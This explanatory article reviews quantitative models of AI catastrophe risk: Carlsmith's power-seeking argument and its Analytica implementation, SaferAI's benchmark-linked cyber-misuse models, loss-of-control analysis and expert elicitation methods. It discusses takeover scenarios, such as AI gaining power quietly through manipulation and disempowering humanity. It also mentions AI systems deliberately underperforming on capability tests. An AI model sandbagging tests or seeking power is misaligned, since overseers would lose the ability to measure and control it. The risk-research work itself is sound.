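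In the Analytica model, the mean falls slightly as uncertainty grows because the team held the medians constant instead of the means. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%. Carlsmith gave four of his premises more than 50% and two less, so four of the means fall and two rise, and the product is slightly lower. The team found that holding the means constant removes this effect.

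Froolow's method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, and there the effect is real. The paradox is that the galaxy seems likely to contain many civilisations, but people have found no sign of any. If there are equally likely to be no other civilisations or 1,000, the average is 500, but the chance that humanity is alone is still 50%. The paradox is about that chance, which depends on the shape of the distribution. People who ask about AI risk want the probability of one event, so if that probability is equally likely to be 1% or 33%, the answer is the average, 17%.

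The shape of the distribution can still matter for planning. Froolow argues that a very low-risk world calls for a different strategy from a very high-risk one, so finding out which we live in would be valuable. Apart from the question about deliberate misuse, the one that best separated simulated totals below 3% from those above 35% was whether an AGI that had begun to cause harm would go on to disempower humanity, so that is a reasonable place to look for evidence. But the spread in the survey comes from differences of opinion, and nobody knows how much of it research could resolve.

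### When the estimates are correlated

Both analyses assume that the covariances between inputs are zero. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs and gives the example of AGI built by emulating human brains, which might affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to align. The Analytica team also thinks the covariances are probably not zero, but the model doesn't include them.

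The covariance is between errors in people's estimates, which is a separate problem from dependence between the premises. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so any one person with definite numbers can validly multiply them. But someone who underestimates how capable a misaligned AI would be, for example, will probably give figures that are too low for both great damage and disempowerment.

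In the two-condition example, suppose the probabilities are either both 0.1 or both 0.9, with equal chance. The chance of catastrophe is then either 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. This is the product of the mean probabilities, 0.25, plus their covariance, 0.16. If catastrophe instead follows unless both conditions hold, the same correlation lowers the mean from 0.75 to 0.59. If one probability is always 0.9 when the other is 0.1, the chance that both conditions hold is always 0.09.

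Assuming independence halves the average risk estimate for the nine reviewers who gave exact numbers for all six premises. Multiplying their average answers gives 5.6%, which is what a simulation with independent draws would give on average. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. The difference comes mainly from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose products are 44% and 30%. The 11.2% figure is the correct average of these nine people's views, but it isn't necessarily a better estimate of the real risk, because it depends on whom Open Philanthropy happened to ask.

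### Weighting inside against outside views

Carlsmith's argument is an inside view, which means that it breaks the event into causal steps. An outside view compares the event with a wider class of similar cases. The Analytica team wanted to include both because a detailed argument can be wrong in ways that nobody notices from within it. The article discusses five outside considerations:

- Humans displaced other species because of their intelligence, and a more intelligent AI could do the same to humans.
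- Many past predictions of human extinction seemed well argued but turned out to be wrong, sometimes because forecasters underestimated how people would respond.
- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history, though the speed of recent economic growth suggests that this period is unusual.
- People who forecast the distant future without feedback have a mixed record.
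- Enthusiasts often exaggerate how much a new technology will change society, and have done so with AI before.

These considerations affect the calculation only through the user, who thinks about them and then enters a credence between 0 and 1 for each of two broad outside views. A credence of 0 means that the considerations imply no risk, and 1 means that they imply certain catastrophe. Some of the considerations appear in the diagram as undefined nodes with dashed arrows, but Analytica ignores these nodes, which serve only as reminders.

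The user then sets weights at three levels. The first set combines the user's own six answers with the reviewers', so users can give more weight to reviewers they trust. The second set combines the two outside views. At the top level, the outside view has a fixed weight of 1 and the user chooses the weight of Carlsmith's argument, so a weight of 3 makes the argument count three times as much as the outside view.

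The description suggests that the last step is an ordinary weighted average. If so, an inside view of 9% and an outside view of 1% combine to 7% when the inside view gets three times the weight, and to 5% with equal weights. Someone who takes the comparison with other species seriously might put the outside view at 50%, which would raise the results to 19% and about 30%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, partly because investors didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon. That choice would matter much more with an outside view of 50% than with one of 1%.

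Averaging suits some of the considerations better than others. The displacement of other species is a reason to expect catastrophe, so it can support its own probability. The poor record of past predictions is mainly a reason to doubt Carlsmith's argument. Someone who discounts the argument because of that record still needs a probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which the record doesn't provide. A reviewer who distrusts long-range forecasts has also probably lowered some of the six answers already, so averaging in the outside view may lower the total a second time for the same doubt.

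### Reviewers who did not accept the six premises

Weighting reviewers only helps when they have given numbers. The model returns a null result for a few reviewers, which the article attributes to their reluctance to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument.

The clearest case is Soares, whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* answers a shorter, three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix. He gives 85% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95% to alignment being much more difficult than building misaligned systems that people would still want to deploy, and 95% to deployed misaligned systems causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, and most of the remaining chance of survival comes from AI taking longer than he expects.

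Soares thinks even 77% is probably too low because of the "multi-stage fallacy". People who split a claim into many stages tend to give each stage a moderate probability, forget to update fully on the earlier stages and overlook other routes to the same outcome, so the product is small whatever the claim is. His last premise combines three of Carlsmith's. To reach 95% for all three together, he would have to give each about 98%, and many people hesitate to write down numbers that high. If he gave each 90% instead, his total would drop from 77% to 59%, although he would have learned nothing new. Kokotajlo had the same worry, and his overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% implied by his six answers.

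Splitting the argument into more premises doesn't have to lower the result, since a careful person's estimates for six premises can lead to the same one as their estimates for three. But someone who starts with a confident answer to a broad premise may set it too high because they never ask which part of it could fail. The split makes Thorstad's and the anonymous engineer's reviews much more useful, because readers can see which steps each reviewer doubts.

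Other objections concern what the premises leave out. Soares points to cases where somebody unintentionally deploys a dangerous system that nobody found attractive. Lifland gives 30% for Carlsmith's scenario but about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. He would also prefer to ask how humanity could reach a stable, safe state, because asking only whether a particular AI will take over makes it easy to forget how many different people might build one. The anonymous computer scientist left the alignment question blank, was unsure about the definition of APS systems, and thought the argument neglected the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI.

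A reviewer who leaves a question blank has no computed total, and the effect on the aggregate depends on which reviewer it is. The products of the nine complete sets of answers average 11%. Adding the other three reviewers' own overall figures raises the average to 15%, almost entirely because of Soares, but lowers the median from 3.5% to just under 3% because the other two have low totals. Answers from incomplete sets also affect the aggregate. Without Soares's 95% for the alignment premise, the calculation that gives 9.1% would give 7.6%, because the median answer to that question would fall from 60% to 50%.

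The team suggests building a version with fewer steps, similar to the one Soares answered, and a separate model in which survival requires several things to go right. Users could then compare both with Carlsmith's version before deciding how much to trust each.

### The workshop's criticisms

The workshop, which a team member held with fellows of the PIBBSS research programme, revealed further problems with individual premises. Participants took the third premise, that alignment is much harder, to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned. This can be true in very different worlds. In one, careful developers already have aligned systems that help defend against a reckless competitor's misaligned systems. In another, early accidents have led to a strong response. In a third, a misaligned system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to react. In a fourth, progress is slow but every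 system is misaligned.

Anyone estimating the fourth premise has to average over all these worlds, and the right weights change again for the fifth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligned defenders exist in half of the worlds where the third premise holds, and that misaligned systems do great damage in 30% of the worlds with defenders and 90% of those without. The fourth premise then has a probability of 60%. Suppose the damage leads to disempowerment 20% of the time with defenders and 80% of the time without. Three quarters of the worlds with great damage have no defenders, so the fifth premise should get 65%. Someone who still assumed an even split between worlds with and without defenders would estimate 50%, and would put both steps together at 30% instead of 39%. If the network had a node for whether aligned defenders exist, with arrows to both premises, it would do this calculation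 automatically. Some participants suggested a smaller change, splitting the third premise into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

The fourth premise also requires over $1 trillion of damage, but some takeovers need not cause much visible damage before it is too late to stop them. People might hand power to an AI that seems aligned and gains its resources legally, or an AI might take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. The participants also weren't sure whether defence spending should count towards the $1 trillion. A reviewer who applies the threshold strictly will give the premise a low probability and exclude these takeovers from the total, while one who applies it loosely will include them, so their estimates would differ even if they expected the same events.

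They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and proposed replacing it with specific skills, such as hacking or economic manipulation. The order in which AI systems acquire these abilities could change the risk. Systems that understand their strategic position before they can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation, which people would notice and treat as a warning. Systems with advanced technical skills but little strategic awareness might do something extremely dangerous, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon, without giving any such warning.

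Finally, the model covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. The participants pointed to structural risks, in which rapid technological or social change leads to an existential catastrophe without any single system or person intending it. MTAIR's earlier map had an output for gradual loss of control, but the six premises have no equivalent. A reviewer who worries mainly about such outcomes could give low answers throughout and appear optimistic in the results.

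## Risk models tied to test results in cybersecurity

Nobody could check the reviewers' answers to Carlsmith's questions against a measurement. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published models of a narrower danger, criminals and states using AI in cyberattacks. The models have one measured input, an AI system's performance on standard hacking tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios. The second paper models each scenario as a Bayesian network that gives the expected damage in dollars per year.

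### From a scenario to a damage figure

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. With advice from cybersecurity experts, the team narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine by dropping those that were unrealistic, historically rare or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving up money or passwords, to gangs extorting small firms and states spying on governments.

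Each scenario has four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, which adds up to $20 million of damage a year.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. The team defines the steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists 14 general aims of attackers, such as getting into a system. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario does, as in an AND gate. Within a step, an OR gate joins methods that an attacker can try one after another, and a CHOICE gate joins methods of which the attacker must commit to one. If two methods each work half the time, independently, the step succeeds 75% of the time with an OR gate and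 50% with a CHOICE gate.

Experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming that the previous step succeeded. As with Carlsmith's premises, these estimates fill in only the table rows where all earlier steps succeeded. The network can therefore give the probability of a successful attack, but not, for example, the probability that one step succeeded given that a later one did.

Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough to condition each step's probability on the previous step alone. This is exact only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones make no further difference. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. A ten-step attack then succeeds 17% of the time, but conditioning each step only on the one before gives 8%, because it ignores the evidence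 of skill from a long run of successes. The scenarios reduce this problem by fixing the type of attacker. An expert who pictures an attack in progress will probably also take all the earlier steps into account.

The team then uses crime statistics, case studies and expert advice to estimate a baseline, which is the damage attackers would cause without useful help from AI. To test the expert review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three, so at least this reviewer was not approving estimates automatically.

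### Linking the factors to test scores

The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the researchers ranked these tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Most of the other benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers.

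For each factor or step, the team picks the more relevant benchmark and five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, it then asks experts to estimate the value of that factor or step if attackers had full access to an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty and no harder. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals demand money to restore a victim's data or keep it private. That model has ten inputs to estimate at five difficulty levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models prompted to act as experts.

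In the network, the benchmark scores are nodes without parents, and arrows run from them to the factors and steps. A score is a common cause, like takeoff speed in the toy network, because a more capable AI can help with several steps of an attack. When a company releases a new AI system, users can enter its scores and recalculate the damage without consulting the experts again.

However, only the scores are measured. The link between a score and an attacker's chance of success comes entirely from expert judgement, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data exist to check that link.

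### Distributions and sampling

For every estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. The team turns these into a beta distribution, a flexible curve between two fixed limits. For a probability, the limits are 0 and 1. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the team uses a version called the PERT distribution, with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b. Its mean is

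mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The value m is the expert's best guess, and the team chooses a and b to fit the expert's range and confidence. If a is 50 attackers, m is 100 and b is 400, the mean is (50 + 400 + 400) / 6, or about 142. The mean is well above m because the range extends much further above m than below it, and multiplying best guesses would ignore this skew.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage and repeats. This keeps each expert's answers together, whereas the simulations of Carlsmith's argument drew the answer to each question separately. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 10% success rate. The first expects 1 successful attack and the second expects 100, for an average of 50.5. Drawing the answers separately would also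 pair each expert's number of attacks with the other's success rate. Both of these pairings give 10 successful attacks, which lowers the average to about 30. Mixing the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers lowered the average risk estimate in the same way.

The simulation still misses some correlation because it draws each of an expert's inputs independently. An expert who overestimates how much a benchmark reveals about real attacks will probably overestimate how much AI helps with several steps.

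### The estimated effect of AI

The team's estimates for current AI refer to the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In seven of the nine scenarios, access to such systems raised expected damage above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks would raise the damage further. The increases did not vary consistently with the attackers' skill.

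In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by states, AI lowered the expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop comes from the shape of the distributions. In the example above, the baseline had a best guess of 100 attackers and a mean of 142. Suppose an estimator raises the best guess to 110 for attackers with AI, but gives a narrow range from 80 to 140. The mean is then also 110, which is 22% below the baseline mean even though the best guess rose by 10%. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the simulated estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the lower expected damage is weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

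The size of the increases is also doubtful. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large. The figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet.

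### Which factors account for the change

The team divided the change in damage among the four factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The factors are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their values with AI, and a factor's Shapley value is the average change its switch makes to the logarithm of the damage, taken over every possible order. Because the four factors multiply, the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of the factor's value with AI to its baseline value. The table shows an invented example.

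| Factor | Growth with AI | Logarithm | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | × 2 | 0.69 | 54% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability of success | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Damage per success | × 1.2 | 0.18 | 14% |
| **Expected damage** | **× 3.6** | **1.28** | **100%** |

No single factor was the main driver across the real scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts reasoned that extra attempts raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into the target, running the attacker's code there and causing the final damage, though this varied widely between scenarios.

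The shares always add up to 100% (counting any falls as positive), so they can look the same for a scenario that AI barely affects and one that it transforms. They also don't identify the best defence, although Murray and colleagues hope that defenders will use such results to set priorities. Halving any of the four factors halves the expected damage, whatever that factor's share of the increase, so a defender also needs to know which factor is cheapest to reduce.

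### Gaps in the inputs

Phishing depends on social engineering, the manipulation of people, which neither benchmark tests. The benchmarks are therefore least relevant to phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated increase. Once AI systems solve every benchmark task, their scores will also no longer show which system is more capable.

The models also assume that the number of attackers is independent of the probability of success, with no arrow from the second to the first. More people will presumably attempt attacks that succeed more often, but a simulation can pair a high success rate with few attackers as easily as with many. This probably makes both the average damage and its spread too small.

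The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, which tends to raise the estimates. They omit entirely new kinds of attack and don't model rare, extreme losses separately, which tends to lower them. AI systems might also perform worse in tests than they could, either because the testers didn't draw out their full abilities or because the systems deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that a node for this possibility would outweigh every other input, because such underperformance would make all the models underestimate the risk at once.

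Events could show that these models are wrong. One implies that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data, enough for security firms to notice. Proving that AI caused the rise would be harder, because AI systems and crime are both changing quickly.

### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Several SaferAI researchers also contributed to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which compares these models with a Bayesian network that some of its authors proposed. The network is designed to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has passed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing the system's deployment. It represents how threats and defences interact, without following each attack step by step. Workshop participants reached no consensus on which type of diagram suits which risk.

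Participants also questioned how detailed a model should be. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all those correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is an argument for smaller models. But smaller models leave out more of the danger, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios covers enough of it. Many current models may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk, which can help people compare safeguards but can't show that a system is safe.

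The models also represent risk at a single point in time, although attackers and defenders respond to each other within days and change their methods from month to month. Adding those responses would require many more inputs. Participants favoured updating a model whenever important evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI, and recording the assumption behind each input so that people can see which assumptions no longer hold.

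Such models are even harder to validate, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts. For example, researchers could have novices attempt a task with or without AI, then compare the difference in results with the model's estimate for that step. They also suggest running several models with different structures. Even if the damage estimates differ, it is useful to find that the same safeguard reduces damage most in every model.

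### Extending the method to loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, which is much closer to Carlsmith's subject. They note that loss of control, unlike cyber risk, has no baseline without AI. The main cyber results compare damage with and without AI, so some errors cancel. If the baseline is double the true value and experts scale up from it, their estimate of the proportional increase can still be right. An estimate for loss of control has to be an absolute probability, so its errors don't cancel in this way.

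Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, who worked on the cyber models, later co-wrote *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which is more sceptical about this extension. It concludes that every stage of the quantitative method breaks down for loss of control. There is no established list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, and no catastrophic loss of control has occurred from which to calculate a rate. Tests of an AI's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) are also too immature to supply inputs. The lack of good propensity tests matters more for an argument about AI systems that seek power themselves than for cyberattacks, where a human attacker supplies the intention.

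Carlucci and colleagues therefore chose three qualitative methods. One, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), maps who is supposed to control what and looks for ways their actions could become unsafe. For instance, an order to stop an AI agent might be correct but arrive too late. The team rejected fault trees, event trees and bowtie diagrams because these look for failed components and a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also used STPA. Its lead editor, Steve Barrett, is another contributor to SaferAI's cyber models.

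These objections apply more strongly to precise numbers than to drawing a graph. Carlsmith's premises divide the problem into steps, although some reviewers rejected the division. The MTAIR project's formula can produce a rate for something that has never happened, but the result depends on the choice of past projects for comparison.

In a graph of the whole catastrophe argument, test scores could inform the nodes about what AI systems can do, such as Carlsmith's first premise. If tests raised that premise from 65% to 100% and his other estimates stayed the same, his overall probability of catastrophe would rise only from about 5% to 8%. The remaining uncertainty would be about incentives, the difficulty of alignment and how people respond to failures, which have no comparable benchmarks.

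## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

Where no benchmark exists, a modeller has to get probabilities from people, and a Bayesian network needs many. A yes-or-no node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so a node with three parents needs 8 and one with five needs 32. The number grows even faster if nodes have more than two states. If a node and its five parents can each be low, medium or high, the parents have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. Each combination needs two probabilities, since the third follows from them, which makes 486.

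People also find conditional probabilities confusing. In an example from *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009), experts can estimate the risk of throat cancer for smokers, but when asked about non-smokers, most give the figure for everyone. In the toy network, an expert who made the same mistake would put the chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff at the overall 18.7% instead of 12.6%, which would raise the overall figure to 23%. The paper advises asking only for probabilities with a single condition, but each probability in the table for a node with five parents has five conditions.

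### Shortcuts for filling in a table

Modellers therefore often ask experts for a few probabilities and calculate the rest with a formula. The best-known formula, Pearl's noisy-OR, treats each parent as a separate cause that may produce the effect. The expert estimates the probability that each cause, acting alone, would produce the effect. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it.

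Suppose a government might restrict AI development because of a serious accident (50%), a public campaign (20%) or a warning from AI companies (10%). If all three happen, the chance of restrictions is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.64

If only the accident and the campaign happen, the probability is 60%. The three numbers fill all eight rows of the table. Modellers often add a base rate for all other causes, and a base rate of 5% would raise the 64% to 66%. With five parents, an expert gives six numbers, including the base rate, instead of 32.

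*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* tried noisy-OR on part of a network about plant disorders, where somebody had already assessed all eight rows of the table for a node with three causes. The table from noisy-OR was almost identical to the assessed one for most purposes. For a node with more states, an extended version of noisy-OR needed 10 numbers instead of 54.

Noisy-OR works badly when causes reinforce each other, as the two failures do in the toy network. It can match the 1% chance of catastrophe when both safeguards work and the chances when one fails, but it gives 23% instead of 60% when both fail. This is because it treats a misaligned AI and a weak government response as causes that act separately.

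With interpolation, the expert fills in a few complete rows, such as the best and worst cases, and a formula estimates the rows between them. The simplest version sets the probability given a single failure halfway between 1% and 60%. The table shows how much each shortcut changes the toy network's result.

| Method | Only governance fails | Only alignment fails | Both fail | Overall chance of catastrophe |
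|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 5% | 20% | 60% | 18.7% |
| Noisy-OR | 5% | 20% | 23% | 10.3% |
| Interpolation | 30.5% | 30.5% | 60% | 27.8% |

The expert could give alignment more weight than governance, but no weights would reproduce the full table. The weights have to add up to 100%, and the increases from the two single failures add up to only 39% of the increase from 1% to 60%.

*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* (Das, 2004) proposed the weighted sum algorithm, a method related to interpolation, for networks in which parent nodes seldom act independently. Experts give probabilities only for combinations of parent states that naturally go together, which they can picture more easily, and the algorithm combines their answers using a weight for each parent. Because it adds the parents' influences, it has the same difficulty as interpolation with failures that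 reinforce each other.

The ranked nodes method suits quantities that run from low to high. It places the states on a scale from 0 to 1, with low covering the bottom third, medium the middle third and high the top third. It then takes a weighted average of the parents' positions and centres a bell curve on it, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the strength of a government's response depends on public concern and international cooperation, with concern counting three times as much. If concern is high and cooperation is low, and we use the middle of each third for simplicity, the average is (3 × 0.83 + 0.17) / 4 = 0.67, on the border between a medium and a strong response. A narrow curve gives about 50% to each, while a wide one, with a standard deviation of 0.3, gives 43% to each and 14% to a weak response. Somebody has to choose the width, which has no obvious meaning to an expert on government.

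*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used two methods, a weighted sum and ranked nodes, to fill in the same two graphs, which a software organisation used to choose product features and screen designs. The weighted sum matched the experts' expectations in 13 of 15 test scenarios, and ranked nodes matched them in 8. Both methods put the options the organisation had chosen near the top. But turning one method's probabilities into the other's would typically mean moving 30% of the probability between outcomes for features and 34% for designs, and in one case 89%. This difference may not matter to a company that only needs to rank features, but it does matter to someone estimating the chance of catastrophe, who needs the probability itself.

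Splitting a node reduces the table by putting new nodes between it and its parents. If two of five parents feed one new node and two feed another, the three tables have 4, 4 and 8 rows, for a total of 16 instead of 32. This assumes that once the state of a new node is known, it makes no difference which of its parents produced it. For example, the toy network's governance node covers both governments and companies, so the network treats a failure by governments and a failure by companies as equally dangerous.

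Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, measured how much accuracy such simplifications lose. They took a 24-row table for anxiety from a network that other researchers had built from about 205,000 health records in Spain, and looked for the closest match each method could produce. Splitting the node needed 8 numbers and was wrong by an average of 2.1 percentage points per row. A general form of noisy-OR needed 9 numbers and was wrong by 2.3 points, and dropping the least important parent needed 12 and was wrong by 2.7. These are best cases, because Drury and colleagues fitted the numbers to the true table. The true probabilities were often low, so an error of two points could be proportionally large.

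### Delphi and IDEA

Experts still have to supply the remaining probabilities, and a Delphi study is one way to ask a group of them. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. If they still disagree at the end, the organiser combines their answers mathematically.

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then compares evidence and reasons, everyone privately revises their estimate, and the organiser combines the results. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, partly to reduce overconfidence, and that they don't have to reach a consensus.

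The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts judged how African plants and animals cope with different land uses. After the discussion, the standard error fell for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. The experts probably came to interpret the questions more consistently, but they may also have influenced one another, so closer agreement doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

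These procedures are expensive and slow. SaferAI used IDEA with nine experts for one of its cyberattack scenarios. According to its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, by Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, describes a faster method. They needed probabilities for a large influence diagram about cancer treatment and had had bad experiences with existing methods, so they designed a scale with both numbers and verbal labels, on which experts marked their answers. They collected many probabilities in little time, but speed alone does not show that the answers were good.

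Drury and colleagues cite British government guidance that recommends starting with rough estimates and saving the formal procedure for the numbers that matter. In the toy network, doubling the 1% chance of catastrophe when both safeguards work adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance. Raising the chance when both fail from 60% to 70% adds 2.3 points, so a modeller with one week of experts' time should use it to refine the 60% estimate.

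### What makes AI catastrophe harder

Experts on AI risk often dispute the concepts in a question, which is harder to resolve than a vague word that a short conversation can clear up. The MTAIR team's example was asking whether mesa-optimizers will emerge. Researchers use the term differently, so their answers would be about different claims. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers may not understand the question well enough to answer it, which would leave a sample of people who take the danger seriously.

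Experts also have to estimate probabilities under conditions they find implausible. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad, gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1% and then had to estimate what would follow if it were true. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance has little reason to think hard about what would happen in one. Raising their probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff from 33% to 66% would raise their overall probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. For someone who gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance, the same change would raise it by 23 points. A modeller who averages the two people's tables row by row gives their answers equal weight, even though the first person had less reason to think carefully about this one.

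There are also no outcomes to check the answers against. Hanea and Nane describe the best-known way of weighting experts by their performance in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and each receives one score for statistical accuracy and another for how informative their estimates are. An organiser could use near-term questions about AI for this, but someone good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may be bad at predicting how governments behave in a crisis. The study of AI catastrophe lacks both relevant data and feedback on outcomes, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that poor probability judgements are common in such fields.

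This lack of feedback also makes it hard to say who is an expert. The MTAIR team thought it depends on the question. AI safety researchers may be the right people to ask what a term means, while evolutionary biologists or cognitive scientists may know more about how intelligence develops. People who propose useful ideas may also be worse at attaching probabilities to them than generalist forecasters with no special knowledge of AI. The team wanted to combine the two groups. It also expected to have trouble recruiting leading researchers, whose time is the most valuable.

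### Pile sorting

The MTAIR team set out to learn how experts think about the subject before asking them for any numbers. David Manheim and two colleagues adapted pile sorting, an interview method from anthropology and sociology. The interviewer gives participants cards with terms related to AI safety and asks them to group the cards in whatever way seems useful. Participants explain their reasoning as they sort, and can add cards for missing ideas or copy a card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks how they understand a term, how the terms in a pile are related, and whether other people would agree with the grouping.

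For example, one person might put "warning shots" in a pile with government policy because accidents could lead to new laws, and another might put it with alignment because accidents show researchers what is going wrong. A modeller who heard both would know to consider arrows from warning shots to policy and to alignment. If the interviewer had first asked for the probability of a warning shot, the two people might have given the same number and the modeller would have missed the difference. But putting ideas in the same pile shows only that they are related, so somebody still has to decide which arrows to draw and in which direction.

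When the team described the method in 2021, they had tried it only internally and had not found a good way to summarise the results beyond long qualitative discussion. They do not seem to have published any later pile sorts with outside experts, and they took the numbers in their next model from the existing reviews of Carlsmith's argument.

### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Splitting a question into parts is worth the work only if it gives better estimates than asking the whole question directly. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave different figures under the two approaches. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but psychologists have compared the two approaches on questions with known answers.

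In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some people estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated components that the researchers multiplied together. The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is 2 for an answer that is twice or half the correct value. For car accidents, splitting the question reduced the average ratio from 93 to 1.9. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities above 3.5 million, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, the ratio rose from 4.9 to 47.

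MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the direct and split ratios. Dividing each direct ratio by the corresponding split ratio gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting an estimate into parts to help with very large, unfamiliar numbers, provided that people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole and don't make the same mistake in each part. If two components are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If all six of Carlsmith's estimates were 10% too low, their product would be 47% too low. A probability of 5% is not extreme in MacGregor and Armstrong's sense, so their success with car accidents is weak evidence that splitting would help people estimate it.

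In an earlier experiment, *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), people gave probability distributions for quantities from an almanac directly, through components that the researchers chose, or through components that they chose themselves. Neither way of splitting the question significantly improved the accuracy of their median estimates or the calibration of their distributions. People tended to guess too low when they answered directly and too high when they split the question. Max Henrion later worked on the Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument.

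Those experiments were about quantities, but Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested probabilities. They ran two experiments with business graduate students and 32 general knowledge questions. The students either gave the probability of an answer directly or considered a related event B first. In the second case, the researchers combined the students' answers mathematically. For a single yes-or-no event, this means averaging the probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is, which is the same identity the AI Safety Camp tree uses.

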